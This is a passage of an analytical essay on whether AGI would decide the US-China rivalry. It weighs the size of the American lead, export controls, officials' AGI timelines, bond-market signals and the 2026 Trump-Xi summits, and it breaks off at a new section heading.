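James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that AGI would not let one nuclear power dominate another, even with a long lead (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). To escape nuclear retaliation, he writes, a country would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence.

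A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could also make the problem harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because missiles are not the only way to deliver a warhead. Fearon suggests that a threatened country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory beforehand, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

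North Korea is Fearon's main example of how little size counts against nuclear weapons. Its population is 7 per cent of America's, its economy is tiny, and the United States has thousands more warheads, yet Washington has not been able to remove the Kim family or stop the country's weapons programme. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

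Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones are meant to get around these obstacles. Fearon replies that if we assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit, we can't discuss policy sensibly, because there would be endless threats and no protection against any of them. Racing to get such powers first would also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

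I find Fearon's argument that a disarming strike wouldn't tempt a sane leader more convincing than his argument that defenders would keep up. He accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against a rival's existing forces, and his countermeasures take time to build. A country might not have that time if its opponent made decades of military progress in two years. Nuclear weapons also protect a country from conquest but not from falling far behind economically. Fearon's argument therefore lowers G a great deal, but not to zero.

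### From invention to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that an invention changes the balance of power only when factories, offices and armies use it. He holds that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, favour the countries that spread them most widely through their economies, which are not always the countries that invent them. In his account, the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy largely because it trained so many mechanical engineers, although it did not lead in much of the advanced science.

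The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country that invented AGI six months before its rival would have only a small head start in adopting it.

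The American military can be slow to adopt new models. Graylin writes that approving a model for classified use can take more than twelve months, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude. Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, gives a reason why better models might not change much. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he argues that AI can help armies observe and strike, but that deciding what to fight for and what risks to take remains a human job. Lindsay also thinks the chance of AGI by 2041 is close to zero, so he would reject a high h as well as a high G.

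One reply is that AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Billions of automated engineers could redesign the factories, and a government that believed a decisive advantage was at stake would be very unlikely to wait a year for paperwork. Fearon's partial answer is that new weapons require thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests and private information, and more intelligence does not remove the conflicts. The two sides differ mainly on how much this would slow a government in a hurry. Past technologies cannot settle the question, because none could do its own engineering.

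### How far behind is China?

The size of the current American lead is easier to measure than its value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. For 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, with a gap of 8 points on the index. The lag in months is a rough measure, however. Epoch AI also found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points would take about seven months.

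The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills, which matter more directly to a military lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On one simulated attack, a 32-step break-in to a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

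AISI warned that this might not continue, because two American models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers jointly tested a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

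Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", since the top American model led by 2.7 per cent in March. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at around 3 per cent. These are differences in scores, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise, so a 3 per cent lead could still mean a lag of six months.

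More recent evidence suggests the gap may be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. Washington had tightened Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and American laboratories had made it harder to train a model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation.

Nearly all these estimates fall between four and nine months, well short of the one to three years that Aschenbrenner compares with the Gulf War. His case for a decisive American advantage today therefore depends on an intelligence explosion fast enough for a lead of months to be decisive. An important limitation is that the estimates compare released models, while G depends on a secret lead. A country that was cheating would presumably not release its best model.

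People can draw opposite policy conclusions from the same estimate of the US lead over China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who did not expect AGI to end the rivalry could conclude from the same figure that the United States had little to lose from a short pause. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow a slowdown, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the reason is fear of losing to China, which better measurements would not remove.

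### Would automated research widen the gap?

Automated AI research could make Chinese models much less capable relative to the leader's, even if their lag in months stayed the same. If the leader improved at three times the present speed and China stayed six and a half months behind, the gap would grow from about 8 points on Epoch's index to 23, nearly the difference between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

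The United States also has more of the computing power that automated researchers need. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China does. If research speed came to depend mostly on computing power, the lag in months might grow as well.

Other considerations suggest a smaller effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each further step in ability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a large advantage in chips yields fewer steps than one might expect. The article also estimates that China, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories closely. China learns from their released models, published techniques and sometimes their secrets. A leader that improved faster would give its followers more to learn from, unless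 it kept its best models to itself.

So far the index shows no sign of an explosion. Epoch AI describes progress since September 2024 as linear, whereas progress should accelerate if research were speeding itself up. This is weak evidence about the future, since the automation of research may have started too recently to affect the trend. But an official who expects AGI in 2029 can keep checking the index before then. If the leading score begins to rise faster each year and China's lag grows, a large G becomes more plausible.

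### What each view implies for a truce

Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner would put G in the hundreds or thousands. A truce is then almost impossible if the median timeline to AGI is three years, unless each country could respond to cheating very quickly. With the payoffs in the table, a government would have to respond within about four months if G were 100, and within about two weeks if it were 1,000. Training a large model in response would probably take longer.

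If Wang, Ding, or Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the prize is small. Suppose that being secretly ahead when AGI arrives is worth 2 extra points a year for as long as the lead lasts. A seven-month lead is then worth about 1.2 points and a three-year lead 6. Both are below the limits in the table, including the 7.6 for a two-year response time. If the rivalry also continues after AGI arrives, δ is higher too. An official could therefore still expect AGI in three years and have good reason to keep a truce, as long as he stopped believing that AGI's arrival would decide the rivalry.

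Someone unsure whether the prize exists should weight G by its probability, and this favours the believers. An official who sees a 3 per cent chance of a prize worth 1,000 has an expected G of 30, just above the limit of 28 for a three-year median and a one-year response time. He therefore does better by cheating, even though he is almost certain that the prize does not exist. Wang complains that arguments about AI turn into Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake outweighs any doubt about whether it is real. The same objection applies to the formula.

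Anyone who counts a 3 per cent chance of dominating the world should also count a 3 per cent chance of starting a war with a nuclear power. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a country might attack its rival's data centres or laboratories if it thought the rival was about to win. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more here than what it can do. A secret programme that looked decisive to Washington could look just as decisive to Beijing if Beijing discovered it. The harm from such an attack, weighted by its probability, should be subtracted from G.

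## Who in Washington and the AI industry expects AGI soon, and has it changed policy toward China?

A short AGI timeline can weaken a truce only if policymakers believe in it. The clearest statements come from the companies building AI, whose leaders have given dates for AGI since 2024.

### The laboratories

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, a higher standard than matching capable humans. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, close to the earliest date Amodei had given.

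Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or 2035. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That October he announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that OpenAI might completely fail to reach it.

A goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company may aim for something it thinks unlikely. An AI that can do AI research might also be poor at most other work. But in Aschenbrenner's argument, automated research starts the intelligence explosion, so anyone who accepts that argument would take the 2028 date seriously.

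Altman and Amodei both lead companies that need enormous investment, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps them attract it. According to a New Yorker story recounted by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. A sales motive fits Amodei less well, since he has more recently called for slower progress.

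### How the idea reached the White House

Americans feared an AI race with China before they feared that AGI was near. Transformer dates the fear of a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending.

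Some of the people who then worked on the chip controls already knew the arguments about AGI. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he worked for Schmidt's commission. Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had been at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, before taking technology posts in Biden's White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global catastrophic risks, funded CSET and also paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

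In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in chips, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible". His reason was that so much other technology depends on advanced chips, and he gave no date for AGI. The export controls followed in October, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

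Transformer says that fear of AGI was part of the motive for the controls, but also that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT. Both could be true if a few advisers held the belief before their superiors did. In that case, fear of AGI would explain the tightening of the controls in 2023 and 2024 better than it explains the original decision. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025 by a writer who has worked with Graylin, describes a similar shift around 2021 and 2022, when people who had wanted to limit computing power to prevent misuse of AI in general came to focus on China and what it might do if it reached AGI first.

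Biden's advisers spoke more openly about the belief as they left office. In January 2025 Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. In March, Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected systems that would fit the term AGI within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". Only Buchanan's remark is a forecast of AGI, since someone who thought AGI was ten years away could agree with Sullivan about how much the next few years matter.

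Neither man named a decision that he would have made differently with a longer timeline. The closest evidence is a January 2025 Axios report, quoted by Transformer. Its reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that every move aimed to keep China "from beating us to the AI punch". This shows that the officials thought they were in a race, but not that they expected it to end soon.

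The most explicit official proposal for a race to AGI came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created to study relations between the two countries. The commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. Critics objected that the commission had offered little evidence that Beijing was itself racing to AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, later became an under secretary of state in the second Trump administration.

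### Trump's officials disagree

Several of Trump's advisers have rejected short timelines. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, said that winning the race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, the two countries are competing for market share, and no single invention would end the contest. Sacks also said that every month of America's lead counts, but he could say that out of concern for market share without expecting AGI soon.

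Vice President JD Vance takes the possibility of dangerous AI more seriously. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027* and that such scenarios worried him. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to. Vance replied that he didn't know, partly because China might keep going while America paused. That concern doesn't depend on how soon he expects AGI.

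According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, Trump told a White House press conference on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". KJZZ's report on the same press conference, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), doesn't include the quotation. If Trump did say it, he probably meant AI in general, since that is how his administration uses "SI". He also told reporters that the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super". According to Frudd, he told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

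Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the same day that the United States must stay ahead. He called Chinese models dangerous because people now use them in cyberattacks, and described American laboratories as the best defence. Neither Trump nor his officials gave a date for AGI in these remarks. The remarks show that the government wants to lead, though some of its members doubt that the race has an end point.

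### Forecasts that keep moving

Experts do not agree on when AGI will arrive. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task without help by 2047. A survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. When the question was instead about the automation of every human occupation, a slightly different event, the researchers' combined forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later.

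Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, have changed their estimates much more. In 2020 their average estimate was that AGI was about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it was about five. The site's definition of AGI requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car with a robot, so AI that could do most office work but lacked this physical skill would not qualify.

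Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed back his forecast during 2025. His median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out in April, and before the end of the year he was talking about 2030. People with long timelines have also had to revise them. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025.

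These changes are large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a government can respond to cheating in a year and thinks the prize for being secretly ahead, G, is worth 100 points. Under the condition that includes a prize, it should cheat if its median forecast for AGI is three years away and keep a truce if it is six. A forecaster's median can move that far in a few months. Restoring a truce after breaking it would take much longer, so a government that expects its estimate to change has some reason to wait before racing.

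### What bond prices imply

Economists have looked for signs of short timelines in interest rates, because bond investors lose money if they misjudge the future. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates after inflation (real rates) would be high if most investors expected AI to soon make everybody far richer or kill everybody. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them by then, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for later. Both groups would lend for long periods only at a high rate.

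The three economists compared countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. They took the modest level of long-term real rates as evidence that markets did not expect either outcome soon.

The arithmetic behind a government's discount factor also suggests that investors expect AGI much later than the laboratories do. Suppose an investor believed that money would be useless to him after AGI, because he would either be dead or have everything he wanted. If his median estimate of the time until AGI were three years, he would demand about 26 percentage points more in annual interest. In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5 per cent. If that whole rate came from the prospect of AGI, the implied median would be about 28 years. Money might keep much of its value after AGI, though, in which case the same rate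 would be compatible with an earlier date.

Andrews and Farboodi tested the idea another way in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by examining American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell, though they should have risen if the releases had persuaded investors that explosive growth or disaster was closer.

Bond prices are an imperfect guide to whether investors expect AGI soon. An investor who is sure of it can't easily profit from being right, because his bet pays off at about the time he expects to stop needing money. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which would push interest rates down even if they expect AGI soon. Still, bond prices suggest that this expectation is much less common among investors as a whole than among the people who run AI laboratories.

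### When chip controls pay

Some officials' belief that AGI will arrive soon could matter a great deal for the export controls. As Wang observed, the drawback of pushing Chinese companies to make their own chips comes later, so how much it matters depends on when officials expect AGI.

Suppose the controls bring the United States the same gain every year until China can replace American chips, which takes Y years. After that they bring a loss every year, because American companies have lost customers and Washington has lost leverage. Suppose too, as in the earlier arithmetic, that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant, that nothing after its arrival counts, and that impatience plays no part. The years after China has caught up then carry a share of 2^(−Y/M) of the total weight, where M is the median arrival time. The years before carry the rest. The controls are worthwhile if

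yearly loss ÷ yearly gain < 2^(Y/M) − 1.

The table shows the largest loss, as a multiple of the gain, that an official should accept.

| Years China needs to replace US chips (Y) | Median of 3 years | Median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 15 | 0.52 |

If China needs eight years, an official who expects AGI in three should impose the controls even if the later yearly loss is five times the earlier yearly gain. An official whose median estimate for AGI is 20 years away should refuse if the loss is more than a third of the gain. These numbers are illustrative and don't account for the possibility that the controls shorten the time China needs.

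They also leave out any advantage from being ahead when AGI arrives, which is the main part of Amodei's case. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. *Machines of Loving Grace* had already described how they might use it, in an "entente strategy" that, according to Transformer, Amodei took from a RAND Corporation draft. Under this strategy, a group of democracies would offer other countries a share in the benefits of AI if they moved towards democracy, and would otherwise face them with superior military power.

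Inferring officials' beliefs from policy is difficult because only the ratio of Y to M matters in the formula. An official who expects AGI in three years and Chinese chips in six has the same case for controls as one who expects AGI in 20 years and Chinese chips in 40. Trump's officials do disagree about Y, the time China needs to make its own chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building them, Reuters reported, while KJZZ quotes Trump saying that if America won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". An official who favors chip controls may therefore think AGI is near, or may just think Chinese chipmakers are slow.

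### What Washington did about chips

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Most of it concerns getting American technology into wide use, through fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, and exports of American AI to allies. It also calls for better enforcement of the chip controls, which China hawks would have wanted whether or not they expected AGI soon.

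The Trump administration reversed itself on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules, and that summer it allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. An official who expected AGI by 2028 and thought the winner would dominate the world would be unlikely to make that deal, because the buyers could use the chips in the years he thought decisive. The deal makes more sense if the aim was revenue and Chinese dependence on American hardware, as Sacks recommended. Few H200s reached China. ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November because Beijing was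 restricting imports.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a China-based company with more than a set amount of computing power. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, the rule treats the supplier as knowing. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so a Chinese laboratory could not train one within the limit.

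The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials fear that buyers will pass them on. It formally abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

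While in Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that Nvidia might be allowed to sell China its Blackwell chips in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. That fits badly with a short AGI timeline. According to *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, he also described the H200s as "sort of semi-obsolete" and predicted that Blackwells would be obsolete in another year.

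Two or three years from that interview is between late 2028 and late 2029. If Trump's median estimate for AGI were three years, he would be proposing to sell China much better chips at about the time he thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived. His reasoning resembles the older approach of staying a couple of generations ahead and selling what is left, which Sullivan rejected in 2022. This is only a remark in an interview, and he may have wanted to please his hosts. In early December, EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported him as saying that two better chips were coming "fairly soon" and that China should not get the technology. If he meant the technology in those new chips, he had not changed his position.

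Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from him. The Straits Times reports that Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren have brought their AI Overwatch Act into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill. It would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. That ban would be very valuable to someone who expects AGI in 2028, but politicians in both parties wanted to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces long before most of them had heard of AGI.

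### Lobbying, commerce and ordinary rivalry

Companies have used the race with China to justify many different requests. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that privacy rules could leave America behind Chinese competitors, two years after he jogged through Tiananmen Square in an apparent attempt to win Beijing's favour. Palantir and Scale AI argued for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI and won large defence contracts. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan and used it to justify every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. None of these arguments depends on AGI arriving soon.

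Technology companies also lobby on both sides of chip export controls. Anthropic wants tight controls, which Nvidia called "misguided". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, opposed tighter ones. Policy was closer to what Anthropic wanted under Biden, then moved towards Nvidia's position under Trump until late 2026. This fits the idea that beliefs about AGI drive policy, since Biden's team included people who expected AGI soon and Trump's includes prominent sceptics, but it fits equally well with each administration listening to different companies. The administrations also differ on trade, alliances and regulation, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

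A controversy over Jensen Huang explains the curbs of November 2026 more simply than any AGI forecast does. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the leading opponent of export controls, resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman. According to the New York Times, American authorities believe Chinese intelligence recruited her. China rejects the report. VOA reports that Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy had driven the new rule. It can explain the rule's timing better than its content, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access in January and lawyers at Morrison Foerster wrote that companies generally expected some of the changes.

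The scandal may also have settled an argument inside the cabinet between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling chips to China, and Bessent, who was more hawkish. The Commerce Department published the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. It looks as if Bessent's side won an existing dispute, and nothing suggests that anyone's AGI timeline had changed.

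Commercial motives remained after Huang resigned. Nvidia's share price fell sharply, and the board reappointed him on 23 November. Trump confirmed that he and other officials had worked behind the scenes to bring him back, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026), a Slovak report based on Agence France-Presse. Trump said he had seen what was happening to the company and its stock. Within eleven days, his administration had restricted Nvidia's customers and helped to restore the executive who had fought such restrictions hardest. Both actions would be consistent with a president trying to protect the company's value and a lead over China at the same time.

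The evidence that short timelines affected policy is strongest for the later Biden years, when officials who expected AGI soon were tightening export controls. Even then, the effect is hard to separate from ordinary rivalry, because the controls had begun earlier and for reasons that would have been enough on their own. The Trump administration's record is easier to explain without a belief that AGI is near. The H200 deal and the Blackwell remark count against such a belief, and every measure that fits it also has another plausible cause.

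### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the first two meetings, they set up bodies to manage trade and investment, agreed to communicate better about AI risks, and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The new Board of Trade first met, by video, on 13 November.

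The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September was due to meet again by November. Some commentators compared the channel for incidents to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said in a speech that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar summary and adds that the dialogue was to advance in Shenzhen.

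According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how the Shenzhen pledge on military AI would work in practice. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ, this was new for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but he did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

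Such agreements are weak evidence of what either government expects. Someone who believed that the rivalry would end in 2029 would still want a telephone line to Beijing in 2027, and pledges without inspections require almost no sacrifice. The agreements would be better evidence that Washington expects a long rivalry if they had required the United States to give up something now in return for Chinese restraint later. Bessent ruled out such a trade on AI development when he said that competition was a separate matter and America must stay ahead.

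A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said on 17 November that the November curbs violated understandings between the two countries, and that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests. Two days later Xi met Trump anyway, after greeting him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were "in charge". Trump was describing a relationship that depends on both men staying in office, and his term ends in January 2029, so its horizon is fairly short even if neither of them expects AGI.

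Trump and Xi's next chance to meet is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. In early December it was uncertain who would come. Trump said China would be represented but did not say at what level, according to RMF24's Polish report *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* If Xi attends, they will meet less than four weeks before their trade truce runs out.

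## Does Beijing share the belief, and what follows if it does not?

The calculations so far used the same timeline for Washington and Beijing, but their timelines probably differ. Leaders of American AI companies expect AGI within a few years, while Chinese officials mostly discuss how quickly factories, hospitals and offices can adopt existing AI. If only one government expects AGI soon, that can be enough to break a truce.

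### The Party and the state

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, launched in August 2025. Its deadlines are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices due to reach a "penetration rate" of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, notes that it is unclear what these percentages measure. China is to become a full AI economy and society by 2035, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean report. A government that expected AGI in 2029 would have little reason to set a 2035 target, although Chinese planners set such targets by habit.

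The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has the same emphasis. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research academy for information technology, discussed the plan in a 2026 article for the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, titled *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"). He expects AI to spread through the whole economy in these years. He also thinks AI is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution", and that Chinese companies can catch up on key technologies within one or two generations of models. But he gives no date for AGI and notes that extra computing power is bringing diminishing returns.

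Yu adds that Xi Jinping considers AI strategically important and has chaired two study sessions on it for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of tasks.

Xi's remarks in 2026 have mostly concerned control and access. On 17 July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, encouraged open-source development, and urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, presumably a reference to American chip controls (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took his presence at the conference as a sign that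 Beijing now treats AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Xi could hold all these views whether he expected AGI soon or decades from now.

Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026) reports that in October the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines on advanced technology. They promised breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology through the "new nationwide system", under which the state directs resources to chosen technologies. They also told officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into new sectors, and threatened to hold them accountable for large losses from blind investment. Leaders who thought AGI would decide the rivalry by 2029 would probably worry more about investing too little than about wasting money.

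The best evidence that the Party takes superintelligence seriously is a mid-November article in its journal *Qiushi*. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slower development, and it may reflect only the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also take its term for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

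### Companies

Chinese AI companies talk about AGI more freely than the government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and might take two, five or ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. More recently, Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who reports both remarks, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu would be an exception.

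Some people in these companies doubt the goal itself. Wang Peng, of Tencent's research institute, argued in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* that once storytellers have set a direction, everyone else can only compete to run fastest along it.

The companies are also spending heavily. According to OhmyNews, ByteDance may spend up to $70 billion on equipment and buildings, Alibaba has sold new shares worth HK$80 billion to pay for AI infrastructure, and Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176 per cent higher than a year earlier. But much of this spending may be for serving customers. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, processed almost three times as much text a day in June 2026 as at the end of 2025.

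A company's goal is not necessarily the state's. Graylin writes that Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they coordinate against the United States, and that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before they made headlines in January 2025. He adds that the state can still direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. It recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

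### Scholars and advisers

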